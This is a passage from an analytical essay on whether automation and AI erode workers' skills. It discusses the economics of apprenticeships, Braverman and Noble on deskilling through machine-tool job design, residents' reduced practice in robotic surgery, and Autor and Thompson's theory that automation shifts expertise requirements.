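At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expert's preferred apprenticeship lasts ten years. If AI alone can produce half as much as a trained person, the apprenticeship shrinks to about seven years, and the expert's gain falls by only 6 percent. If AI can produce 80 percent as much, the apprenticeship shrinks to just over two years and the gain falls by about half. Apprenticeships therefore fail when the expert's gain no longer covers the cost of taking someone on, not as soon as the ratio drops below e. Until then, a shorter apprenticeship lets the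 beginner become an expert sooner.

An employer could estimate this ratio for a particular job, but it may change as AI improves, and it falls if AI alone improves faster than people working with AI. The routine work that beginners used to offer is also the easiest to replace. In an experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), the complexity of entry-level tasks significantly affected managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring another beginner.

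### Employers who train and rivals who benefit

Even an employer that can afford to train workers may hesitate if they can leave once trained. *Managing the Human Fallback* examines this in a model where employers decide how much to involve workers in tasks that AI does better. Involving them builds skill but reduces current output. For example, suppose AI alone would complete 90 percent of a set of tasks correctly and a worker alone 30 percent. With the values in one of the paper's illustrations, fully involving the worker lowers the share completed correctly to 60 percent while the AI is working.

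In this model, two identical employers compete for the same workers and both pay the standard market wage, so they can compete only on how much skill their jobs build. If workers largely ignore this difference, the result is Becker's underinvestment, in which each employer involves workers no more, and usually less, than it would if the workers could not leave.

In one example, one employer involves its workers fully and the other does not involve them at all. When workers choose their employer again, some of the newly skilled ones move to the employer that did not train them. That employer earns 7.732 per worker, less than 4 percent more than the 7.465 earned by the one that paid for the training. The example also assumes an AI system that fails 72 percent of the time at first. It shows that free riding can be profitable, but it is not evidence that free riding is common.

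If workers care a lot about building skill, competition can instead lead employers to invest in it, because an employer that neglects their skill has trouble attracting them. But the employer then has most reason to invest in workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output less and additional skill is worth more to them. An employer whose workers cannot leave invests most in the least skilled. Competition for workers may therefore protect experienced staff from losing skill but do little for beginners who miss the chance to learn.

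### A loss that no private bargain can prevent

A bank willing to lend against future skill would solve the problem in the worked example, but not the one described in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, workers learn from whatever tasks employers leave to people, and the skills are useful throughout an industry. Each employer is too small to affect how much the industry's workers learn, so it ignores their learning when it automates. A single worker cannot fix this by accepting lower pay, because one worker's wage is too small to change an employer's decision about machines.

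The workers in this model eventually become managers, who use the same technology to create new tasks. Cheaper technology therefore helps learning in an industry that starts with plenty of it, because the many skilled managers create more tasks for beginners to learn from. If the industry starts with little learning, cheaper technology mainly replaces beginners, and learning can fall to zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result for the knowledge a whole society shares.

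Employers' profits are about the same in both situations, so almost all of the loss falls on workers. An employer would therefore see little sign in its accounts that its industry was heading for the trap.

### What could fill the gap

Subsidies are the simplest remedy for the employer in the worked example. A payment of 30 per beginner would cover its loss at the old wage, and a payment of 35 would restore its old profit. Several governments already subsidize training. Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms deliver certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the United States, Medicare helps hospitals pay to train doctors. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes extending the residency model to other industries, with money from companies that automate entry-level roles.

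These programs may not have increased training, because an employer can collect a subsidy for people it would have trained anyway. If eight of every ten subsidized beginners would have been trained without the money, a subsidy of 30 each costs 150 for every additional person trained. That could still be worthwhile if the training is worth 100 to the beginner and a great deal to others, but not if only the beginner gains. Neither Silicon Continent nor Kellogg Insight reports whether the schemes it recommends increased training, so their case for those schemes is theoretical.

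A test would compare similar employers or regions with and without the subsidy and count everyone who received training, including those whose employers never claimed the money. It would also need to measure how well people perform unaided some years later, because a subsidy paid for each certificate could produce more certificates without producing more people who can do the work.

Loans put the cost of training on the person who benefits. A beginner could borrow 30, pay it to the employer for training and repay the loan from later earnings. A private lender can't repossess a skill if the borrower defaults, but a government could lend instead and collect repayments through the tax system. The beginner would still bear the risk that a better machine makes the new skill worthless before the loan is repaid. That risk could discourage people from borrowing even when training is a good investment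 on average.

Contracts that bind trainees could work without public money. Suppose a trained worker produces 60 a year and agrees to accept 50 for three years. The employer then recovers the 30 it lost, ignoring interest. Kellogg Insight lists such agreements as a possible remedy but warns of a significant cost to the apprentice. A court can easily establish whether a trainee stayed for three years, but tacit knowledge is difficult to observe, so it is much harder to establish whether the employer taught them anything. An employer could therefore hold a trainee to the agreement while training them poorly.

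Rivals could also share the cost of training through an industry-wide group, as Silicon Continent suggests. A company would then lose less when a rival hires away its trained workers, because the rival would have paid part of the cost. But unless membership is compulsory, each company would still prefer to stay outside and hire the workers the group trains.

Rayo's preferred remedy is for universities to prepare students well enough to contribute more than AI from their first day at work. In the worked example, this raises the value of the beginner's work above 10. But universities are better placed to teach general principles than tacit knowledge. If Ide is right that people acquire expertise mainly beside experts, beginners will still need a job alongside experts, though better schooling can help them get one.

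None of these arrangements fully solves the problem Afrouzi and colleagues describe, because each employer would still ignore how its automation affects learning across the industry. The researchers propose a tax on profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on new ones. A general tax on the technology could backfire because managers also use it to create the tasks from which beginners learn. But a tax authority would struggle to separate the two uses when the same software subscription covers both.

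### Why the loss can still be the default

Defenders of the first view can accept all of this and still argue that skill will be lost by default. Markets for training have long been incomplete because people cannot borrow against their future skill. If routine work used to provide the missing training and machines now do that work, skill will decline until somebody creates another way to train people. Catalini and colleagues, who also expect a decline by default, want governments to fund simulators for a much wider range of work, extending the training they already subsidize in aviation, medicine and defense.

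This reply is correct where beginners' routine work paid for their training and nothing has replaced it. But it doesn't show what automation does by default, because that varies between occupations. An apprenticeship can remain profitable without any policy to support it if AI raises the output of trained people enough, and the best experts may take on more beginners if the technology saves them enough time.

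Unlike Gan and Gan's organization, the employer in the worked example may badly want more experts in ten years but be unable to train them without losing money. Subsidies or loans could solve that problem, but they would not give either employer a reason to maintain a skill it no longer expects to need.

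## The view that managers' choices about job design decide the outcome

After a machine takes over a task, people still have work to do around it, and managers decide who does what. On the view that job design matters most, their decisions largely determine whether workers remain skilled. One employer may have its workers only load parts and press buttons, while another with the same machine teaches them to program it. If this view is right, managers could prevent much of the loss of skill without a subsidy or a different machine.

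### Separating planning from doing

Harry Braverman, a metalworker who later became a publisher, gave this view its most influential form in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A craft worker such as a machinist plans a job and then carries it out. Braverman argued that managers separated these tasks, moving the planning into an office and leaving workers in the shop to follow instructions.

One reason managers divide up skilled work is to cut labor costs. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them need a craftsman's skill. A craftsman paid 40 an hour would cost 400 for the whole job. If the craftsman does only those two hours and somebody paid 15 an hour does the rest, the job costs 200.

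The other reason is control, because workers who alone know how long a job should take can also decide how fast to work. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management," tried to end this by moving machinists' knowledge into managers' handbooks. Elwell's *Harry Braverman on the Detailed Division of Labor* describes deskilling as a systematic effort, so in Braverman's account the loss of skill is deliberate. Gan and Gan's organization would keep its experts' skill if it cost less to maintain, but Braverman's managers might still want to get rid of it because skilled workers are harder to replace and direct.

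Braverman thought competition pushed managers to split planning from doing. Many later researchers accepted that managers often try to do this, but did not treat the result as inevitable.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian Noble (1979) traced how American engineers automated these tools after the Second World War.

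General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions, and playing the tape back produced copies. The rival system, numerical control, relied on a programmer instead of a machinist's motions. The programmer converted the drawing of a part into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

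Numerical control won out over record-playback, partly for technical reasons. The US Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that record-playback could not make. It spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to put more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories.

Noble argues that managers also wanted control over the work. After a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who worked on both systems explained that the machinist controlled speeds and output under record-playback, while management controlled them under numerical control. GE's engineers had started their project soon after a machinist-led strike in 1946, the biggest in the company's history.

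These interviews are good evidence that some engineers and managers wanted control. But they cannot show that record-playback would have won without that motive, since the Air Force's money and technical requirements also favored its rival. Noble acknowledges the technical reasons but emphasizes control because other histories usually leave it out.

Record-playback might not have preserved much practice either. Its promoters also expected unskilled operators to run the machine once a tape existed (Noble, *Forces of Production*, 1984, reissued 2011). A machinist who used to cut 100 identical parts would have cut only the first. A third system, Specialmatic, let machinists program the machine themselves with keys and dials (Rough Type, *The politics of programming*). Its inventor, Felix Caruthers, was one of the few designers who expected operators to keep intervening during production.

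### The same machine in different plants

By the 1970s, operators could edit programs at the machine if their employer let them. Noble compared two plants that made similar products with similar numbers of employees and the same types of machine. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on a late shift, when no programmers were around, the machine was likely to stay idle for the rest of the night.

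At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, every operator learned programming. Operators changed the order of cuts, added steps and sometimes restructured a whole program. When they were satisfied, they produced a corrected tape, which went into the plant's library after a programmer approved it.

The machine clearly did not determine either arrangement, but Kongsberg's managers did not freely choose theirs. The metalworkers' union there was unusually strong. It had hired its own computer researchers and won a right to take part in decisions about technology. Noble calls the plant unusual even for Norway.

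Managers may also give up an arrangement that works. In one American experiment that Noble describes, machine operators worked without foremen or a time clock, scheduled their own parts and learned some programming. Absenteeism, turnover and scrap all fell, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. It said extending the program, which included a bonus, would cost too much. A union official said the company was losing control of its workers.

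Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) compares plants that let blue-collar workers program with those that did not. It uses a 1986–87 survey of production managers in a random sample of plants across 21 industries. The technology and the market for the product did not determine the choice on their own. Small plants owned by small firms tended to offer the most opportunity to gain skill, even after accounting for technical and economic conditions.

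A likely reason is that a small shop can't keep a full-time programmer busy. If so, workers there gained a skill even though nobody set out to protect it, which counts against the claim that automation erodes skill by default everywhere. However, the survey recorded workers' duties and not their unaided performance, and an operator who learns to program may still lose the feel for cutting metal by hand.

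Small shops also had a minority of the machines. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the head of a tool and die company wrote that, in his experience, numerical control had never worked without an experienced machinist in charge. The journalist James Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled equipment.

Even large plants needed more skill than their managers had planned for. Cutting tools wear down and castings vary, so an operator who only pressed buttons could ruin an expensive part. According to Noble, many manufacturers put unskilled people on the new machines, quickly saw the mistake and upgraded the jobs. Operators also kept some control of the pace. They commonly turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent.

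Noble therefore criticizes Braverman for inferring what happened on the shop floor from what managers intended. But the machinists were important partly because the machines were unreliable. As the machines became more reliable, managers could try again to do without the machinists.

### Replacing judgment or informing it

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) explains why the same computer system can have opposite effects on workers' skill. A pulp mill's sensors let a computer adjust the process and also produce a detailed record of it. Managers can use the system to "automate," replacing workers' judgment, or to "informate," giving workers the data and teaching them to interpret it.

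Informating does not preserve the old skill. Mill operators who once judged pulp by feel had to learn to reason about numbers on a screen. They may become better at diagnosing the process overall but less able to check the machine independently, because they can no longer catch a sensor error by touching the pulp.

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank that used software to help value companies. Junior analysts increasingly collected the software's raw reports and handed them to senior partners, who did the analysis. One group instead had juniors and seniors analyze the reports together.

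The joint work was slower and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned to manage a whole valuation. They also discovered that software packages the firm had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The firm might never have learned this under its usual division of labor, so it had been losing a check on its software as well as a way to train people.

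Designers can also build the division of labor into the software. Some audit software fixes the order of an auditor's work and requires a sign-off on every minor document before the auditor can continue. *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018) reviews research on the effects of such software. In a 2014 case study by Dowling and Leech, new auditors felt that the system made them far more knowledgeable, but experienced ones complained that it kept them from concentrating on the riskiest areas.

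The new auditors' confidence may have been misplaced. Dowling, Leech and Moroney found in 2008 that auditors who had worked with highly restrictive software did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. They had apparently learned less in the same number of years. Accounting firms choose their own software and may also differ in hiring or training, which could explain some of the gap.

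Software can also teach its users while they work. Sutton and colleagues report an experimental system that matched its explanations to the user's level of knowledge and arranged information on the screen the way experts group it. Its users began to organize their knowledge more like experts. Earlier systems that only added explanations had produced modest gains or none. Users who organize their knowledge like experts may still be unable to do an audit without the software.

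*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* makes a similar argument about AI tools for programming, based on a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in August 2026. About 37 percent of the answers described work that had been out of reach or impractical before AI. The researchers argue that developers can build their judgment by learning from the AI system and writing down the standards it should meet, or become hollow orchestrators by approving work they no longer understand. The researchers asked developers what new work they could do, not how well they could judge the results, so the survey cannot show how many developers are on either path.

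### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

Robotic surgery is the best-studied case of a machine taking away beginners' practice without anyone intending it. In open surgery, a senior surgeon can't do most of the work alone, so a resident (a surgeon in training) has to help throughout and learns by helping. The da Vinci robot lets one surgeon control four instrument arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. This made the trainee "optional," as researcher Matt Beane puts it in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

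Beane observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Residents got one-tenth to one-twentieth as much operating time with the robot as in open surgery. Beane says that in a typical four-hour robotic operation, a resident would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes, about 6 percent of the time. Residents spent much of the rest watching, or clearing smoke and fluid from the patient.

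The senior surgeons had good reasons to keep the controls. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane describes watching an expert remove potentially cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident struggle with the same task for forty. The robot's manufacturer had introduced a second console so that a surgeon could hand over control, but it did not noticeably increase residents' practice at the hospitals Beane studied. The residents and senior surgeons Zhao interviewed all thought two consoles were necessary to get the most teaching out of the robot, but the second console helps only if the surgeon is willing to hand over the operation.

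*Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) found that a minority of residents learned anyway, in ways that bent the profession's norms. Some had concentrated on robotics since medical school at the expense of general training. Others spent long hours on simulators and watched recorded operations on YouTube. Many found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. For instance, urology residents rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well and were more willing to let them operate.

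Beane calls this "shadow learning" and does not recommend copying it. Once senior surgeons saw that a resident could operate well, they gave that resident more time at the console, which left less for the others. Many of the successful residents had also specialized in robotics but were heading for jobs that needed general surgeons. Beane thought that about one in five residents at leading institutions were succeeding, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. The rest could still legally perform robotic surgery when they finished training.

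This is missed learning rather than skill erosion. It is also weaker evidence for the effect of job design than the comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg, because Beane did not compare hospitals that had deliberately organized training in different ways. The residents who succeeded may have been more talented or determined from the start. The fieldwork does support the claim that when a machine makes a beginner's help unnecessary and nobody redesigns the training, most beginners get too little practice. Hospitals could redesign it, for example by scheduling simulator sessions during working hours. Robohub reports that at most hospitals, residents had to give up sleep or family time to practice on the simulator.

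### Whether skill fell as Braverman predicted

Some critics accuse Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this charge in his introduction. A more serious objection is that researchers who study a declining craft will find lost skill but may overlook the new jobs that the machine created elsewhere. When OTA, the office that then advised the US Congress on technology, visited firms that had automated, it found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one, but that maintenance had become more challenging.

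Braverman's defenders can reply that the maintenance technician's gain does not help the machinist. This is a fair point about machinists, but it does not show whether the factory as a whole became less skilled.

Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, followed 57 machining jobs in the American machinery industry rather than just a few crafts. Thirty years of numerical control lowered their average skill level by about 1 percent on one measure and made no significant difference on another, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of skill.

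A small group of jobs may have changed much more than the average, because the technology spread slowly. Only 11 percent of machine tools in American metalworking were computer-controlled in the late 1980s, according to a study Kelley co-wrote, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*. If only 11 percent of Keefe's jobs had changed, a 1 percent fall in the average would mean a fall of about 9 percent in those jobs, which would still be far from the transformation Braverman described.

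Job requirements also don't show how many people still have the skill. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) found that industries more exposed to these machines between 1970 and 2010 became more productive and cut production jobs. A country can therefore end up with fewer practiced machinists even if every remaining job is as demanding as before. Union members escaped this job loss, which fits Noble's argument that a machine's effects depend partly on workers' bargaining power.

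### How much choice managers have

If a rival can produce more cheaply with less skilled workers, a manager who wants to preserve skill may not be able to afford it. The manager would then have no real choice about job design, and cost saving would be the cause of the skill loss.

Noble's history suggests that managers had more freedom than this. Air Force money protected many early buyers of numerical control from the cost of their decisions, and firms rarely checked whether a machine had paid for itself. Kelley's survey also found differences between large and small organizations that technical and economic conditions did not explain.

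Competition does not always favor the arrangement that requires less skill either. When GE locked the controls at Lynn, it lost production time whenever a machine stood idle overnight. Many companies began to rethink job design in the 1970s because traditional jobs failed to motivate people, according to the National Academies' *Human Resource Practices for Implementing Advanced Manufacturing Technology* (1986). But OTA found only limited evidence that using automation to improve jobs made firms more efficient overall.

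Managers have the most freedom to design jobs that build skill when those designs also improve current output, as may have happened at Kongsberg, and much less when teaching slows the work. A hospital that lets a resident take forty minutes over a ten-minute task loses half an hour, and the surgeon it trains may spend the next thirty years working elsewhere.

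## The view that automation shifts skill upward

Supporters of this view argue that machines usually take over repetitive tasks, so people spend more of their time on tasks that require judgment. In their view, old skills fade, but others at least as demanding replace them. For example, a machinist who stops cutting metal by hand may learn to program the machine that does it. If they are right, a researcher who measures only the fading skills will mistake a change in what people know for a loss.

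Adam Smith and Karl Marx thought that new technology mainly reduced the skill workers needed, as did Braverman later. But Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, saw that machines could also make skilled workers more valuable, according to Brugger and Gehrke (2018).

### How removing a task changes a job

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer an explanation of how automation can either raise or lower the skill a job requires. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Some of these tasks need training, while almost any adult could do the others. Automating the easy tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, while automating the hard ones makes it easier and lets less expert people do the job.

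Suppose an accounting clerk spends half the week recording transactions, which rates 2 on a scale of difficulty, and half deciding how to treat unusual ones, which rates 6. The average difficulty of the job is 4. Software that records the transactions raises it to 6. Now suppose an inventory clerk spends half the week pricing goods and checking them against specifications, which rates 5, and half counting and shelving them, which rates 1. Software that does the pricing and checking lowers the average from 3 to 1.

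The theory also predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions. When a job becomes harder, fewer people are qualified for it, so pay rises and employment falls. When it becomes easier, more people can enter it, so employment rises and pay falls. Both patterns appeared in American clerical jobs between 1980 and 2018, as computers took over routine tasks.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
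|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent, compared with about a quarter for all American workers, while the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks started out better paid, but their pay fell by 13 percent as their numbers grew by 175 percent. Accounting jobs may have declined because qualified people were scarce, though Autor and Thompson accept that software may instead have made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer.

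They tested the theory on 303 occupations by comparing official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise of each task by the words used to describe it, assuming that expert work requires uncommon words specific to a field, such as an electrician's "conduits." Proofreaders lost easy tasks, such as placing a proof and the original side by side on a reading board, while dispatchers lost expert ones, such as rerouting telegraph circuits. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise of a job's tasks was associated with an 18 percent rise in pay.

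Autor and Thompson also calculated how each job would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, which are the easiest for computers to take over. The expertise a job required generally rose or fell as this calculation predicted, and pay moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that automation drove some of the change, although vocabulary is a rough guide to difficulty. Managers' jobs, for example, get low ratings because their descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans."

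Expertise requirements rose in 10 of 12 broad occupational groups, but the overall average rise over 38 years was only about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in expertise requirements between a proofreader and an electrician is about 40 times as large.

Counting occupations can also exaggerate the shift, because the theory predicts that jobs employ fewer people as they come to require more expertise. The share of clerks in the table who worked in accounting, the job that became harder, fell from three-quarters in 1980 to less than half in 2018.

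A harder job also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has learned anything new. The accounting clerk in the example could already deal with unusual transactions, but now gets twice as much practice with them. In the simple equation for a stock of skill, doubling practice eventually doubles the skill. Meanwhile, the clerk's bookkeeping skill fades. On this account, automation gives people deeper skill in a narrower range of tasks, whether or not they also learn from the machine's output, as Go players and customer-support workers may.

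Supporters can add that technology creates new tasks as well as removing old ones. Management support staff, for instance, must now protect data with encryption and firewalls. New kinds of work tend to require scarce expertise and pay more as a result, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarizes research by Autor and colleagues. It reports that factories built in the United States during the Second World War seem to have helped local people move into better-paid, more expert work.

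But new jobs do not always require more skill. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) argues that technology is moving workers to new jobs more than it is eliminating the need for them. He describes a warehouse near Boston where robots bring shelves to employees, who pick out items and box them. Autor and Thompson use boxing lightweight items as an example of a task that needs no training.

### Weavers who learned to run more looms

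The power loom is a difficult case for this view because it is famous for destroying a craft. In 1802, an American weaver worked at a single handloom. A century later, a weaver ran seven or eight power looms and produced more than 25 times as much cloth per hour (Bessen, 2008, *More Machines or Better Machines?*).

The first power looms automated the basic motions of weaving, such as sending the shuttle through the threads. Weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and catch errors before they ruined the cloth. A loom usually stood idle while its weaver did this, so output depended heavily on the weaver's skill. A loom that could weave four yards an hour would produce three if it ran 75 percent of the time. A new weaver might keep it running only 20 percent of the time and produce less than one yard an hour.

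Payroll records from a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, show that new weavers took six months or longer to become proficient. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Those who started with three or four looms took longer than those who started with two. Bessen estimates that the mill lost 2,783 yards of output when it trained a beginner on two looms and 10,502 yards when it trained one on three.

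In 1842, the mill gave each weaver a third loom. Most of the weavers were experienced, but they could not keep up, so the mill slowed the looms by about 15 percent. The weavers took about a year and a half to learn to run three looms at the original speed. Between 1835 and 1855, output per weaver rose from about 7 yards an hour to about 13, although the mill kept essentially the same looms. Bessen attributes at most a tenth of this growth to inventions and other technical changes, and most of the rest to what the weavers learned on the job.

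Output per weaver showed no clear increase until early 1844. If harder work were the whole explanation for the increase, as some historians have argued, output should have been highest in June and July of 1842, when the weavers already had their third loom and the mill had not yet cut the pay for each piece of cloth. The weavers may well have worked harder too, but the extra effort apparently raised output only after they had learned to manage the third loom.

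Lowell's weavers became more skilled without earning much more. From 1835 to 1855, their hourly wages rose by less than 10 percent while their output rose by about 80 percent. Unskilled men's wages rose by 23 percent over the same period. British printers, by contrast, kept their high pay even after technology could replace their craft. *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (Bessen, 2011) reports that weavers' wages did eventually increase and inequality fell.

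Slow wage growth may also help explain why the mill invested in training. Acemoglu and Pischke argued that an employer can recover the cost of training if wages rise more slowly than output. Although the loom made greater skill useful, the mill did not develop that skill until doing so became profitable. Bessen calculates that giving weavers a third loom would not have been worthwhile before 1842. By then, cloth prices had fallen relative to wages, so the output lost during training cost less, and weavers were staying longer at the mill.

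Power-loom weavers clearly became more skilled over the nineteenth century. It is less clear that running several looms ever required more skill than weaving by hand, because the two jobs used different skills and the Lowell records cover only power-loom weaving. The kind of work weavers did also changed in Japan, where the economist Tetsuji Okazaki found that power looms in the early twentieth-century silk industry took over weavers' routine tasks and left them to concentrate on others, such as stopping the looms and supplying thread.

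### Valve makers who needed better operators

Valves control the flow of liquids and gases through pipes. Skilled machinists once made them on hand-operated machine tools, but American plants had largely switched to computer-controlled tools by the time of a survey described in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2006). The survey asked 212 plants about changes between 1997 and 2002.

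During those five years, 74 percent of the plants bought at least one new computer-controlled tool. The latest tools could cut a piece of metal from more angles without an operator having to reposition it. At one plant, a product that had needed seven machines in 1980 needed only two by 2002. Some plants also adopted central computers that coordinated several machines, sensors that measured finished parts, or software for designing valves in three dimensions.

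The researchers asked whether mathematics, computer use, programming, problem-solving and engineering knowledge had become more important for machine operators. For each skill, most plants reported that it had. Plants that had bought new computer-controlled tools were more likely to report a greater need for every skill except mathematics.

Setting up a machine for a new product is the most skilled part of the work, and the median setup time for a plant's main product fell from 3 hours to 1.5. If the plants had kept making the same valves in the same quantities, they might have needed less skill. But faster setup made small custom orders cheaper to produce, and plants that bought new tools tended to shift toward custom work.

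Each custom order requires another setup, in which the operator programs the machine, makes a test part and corrects any errors in the program. Demand for skill therefore rose partly because plants changed what they sold. A plant that used the same tools to make standard valves more cheaply might have needed less skill, so the effect on skill depended on managers' decisions.

Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues found the same rise in skill requirements at British valve plants (*International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies*, 2009). This makes it less likely that the American result was peculiar to US factories.

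The valve survey seems to conflict with Keefe's finding that thirty years of numerical control barely changed the average skill level of machining jobs, possibly because it covered operators of newer and more flexible machines than those Keefe studied. The survey also relied on what plants reported about the skills they needed.

Reports like these cannot show how skilled the operators were. The newer tools increasingly did the routine machining, such as positioning the metal and choosing the cutting tool, and nobody tested whether operators could still do it themselves. The valve plants are good evidence that automation can create demand for harder skills, but weaker evidence that workers acquired them.

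### When losing a skill costs nothing

Losing a skill that nobody needs may do no harm, even if no new skill replaces it. History supports this argument from obsolescence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that Plato objected to writing because it would weaken memory, yet few people today think that literacy has made humanity less intelligent. It also cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. However, those students were still learning mathematics, so the studies do not show what would happen if people stopped learning arithmetic because calculators could do it.

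One way to test whether a skill is obsolete is to ask who would need it if the machine failed. When a power loom breaks, the mill produces less cloth until someone repairs the loom. Nobody has to weave the missing cloth by hand, and the repair takes a mechanic's knowledge more than a handloom weaver's. By this test, handloom weaving is obsolete in the mill, though people may still value the craft for other reasons.

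Whether a skill is safe to lose can change over time, as it did for celestial navigation once the Navy began to worry about attacks on GPS. Losing a skill is fairly safe if people can relearn it in a few weeks when they need it, but much riskier if it takes years to rebuild, especially when the last teachers are retiring.

Machines can also fail without stopping. Inventory clerks once had to flag goods priced below the government's support price, but computers took over that task. If the software starts missing these prices, the goods still move through the warehouse as usual, and a clerk hired only to count and shelve them may not notice anything wrong. People can easily tell when a loom has broken, but they may need the skill that software replaced to notice when it makes plausible errors.

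Autor and Thompson's model assumes that once a machine takes over a task, nobody in the economy needs the expertise for it. This simplification is reasonable for studying wages, because employers generally stop paying for a skill they no longer use. But it prevents the model from showing whether a skill is safe to lose. If somebody still has to check the machine, the skill keeps some of its value even when no employer advertises for it.

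Automation often makes only part of a skill obsolete. A valve operator no longer needs an old machinist's hand control, but still has to recognize a bad cut on the test part and work out which instruction caused it. An accountant may never need to add a long column of figures by hand, but should be able to see that a total is ten times too large. An employer could keep the parts of a skill that are still needed without preserving the whole craft. But people may have learned to recognize errors by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

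Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests that earlier tools stored information or did calculations while people still composed their own thoughts, whereas generative AI does the composing too. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with limited evidence. It also reports that AI has outperformed human experts on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. If machines take over the hardest tasks in a job and leave the easy ones, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that the job will require less expertise, as happened to inventory clerks.

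### Gains for some people and losses for others

An occupation can become more skilled while many of the people who used to work in it become worse off. In a survey of valve plants, those that bought new computer-controlled tools had, on average, one more operator of these tools and 14 fewer other production workers afterward. The survey did not follow individuals, so some of the 14 may have become operators, but there were few new operator jobs.

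Autor and Thompson face a similar problem, because pay in an occupation can rise when existing workers earn more or when more capable people replace them. They try to separate these effects but cannot do so with confidence. Accounting clerks' higher pay therefore does not show that the clerks of 1980 moved up to more skilled work. Some may have, while others lost their jobs to software.

The power loom in Britain shows how large the losses can be. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that machines displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid handloom weavers in a few decades. A smaller number of power-loom workers replaced them. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) recounts that as cotton output and profits boomed, weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades.

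Those handloom weavers had benefited from an earlier machine. Allen (2017) explains in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that when factory spinning expanded in the 1780s, the industry needed far more handloom weavers to turn the extra yarn into cloth. This created a "golden age" for the weavers, which ended when power looms spread and the price of cloth fell. The spinning machines mostly hurt hand spinners, who were almost all women and children working at home, according to the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters*.

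The mills at Lowell filled their weaving rooms largely with young New England women, and later with many Irish immigrants. These workers became more skilled, but that did nothing for ruined handloom weavers in Lancashire, and it took decades to bring much higher pay. Someone concerned only with the total amount of skill in an economy might accept this exchange, but judging whether automation preserves the skill of the people it affects requires counting the handloom weavers' loss separately.

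### Whether anyone teaches the new skills

Automation can raise the skill a job requires without enough people acquiring that skill. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay rises in the harder job because few people are qualified for it. High pay should encourage more people to train, but if it stays high for decades, the supply of skilled people may not have caught up. A wage increase can therefore be a sign both that a skill has become more valuable and that too few people have it.

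The easy tasks that machines take over may also be the ones that gave beginners a way into the occupation. Suppose a firm used to hire new accounting clerks to record transactions, and they gradually learned to handle the unusual ones. Once software does the recording, the firm wants only people who can already handle unusual transactions. Removing the beginners' tasks raises the average expertise of the job, at least for a while, but it also stops the firm from training the experts it needs.

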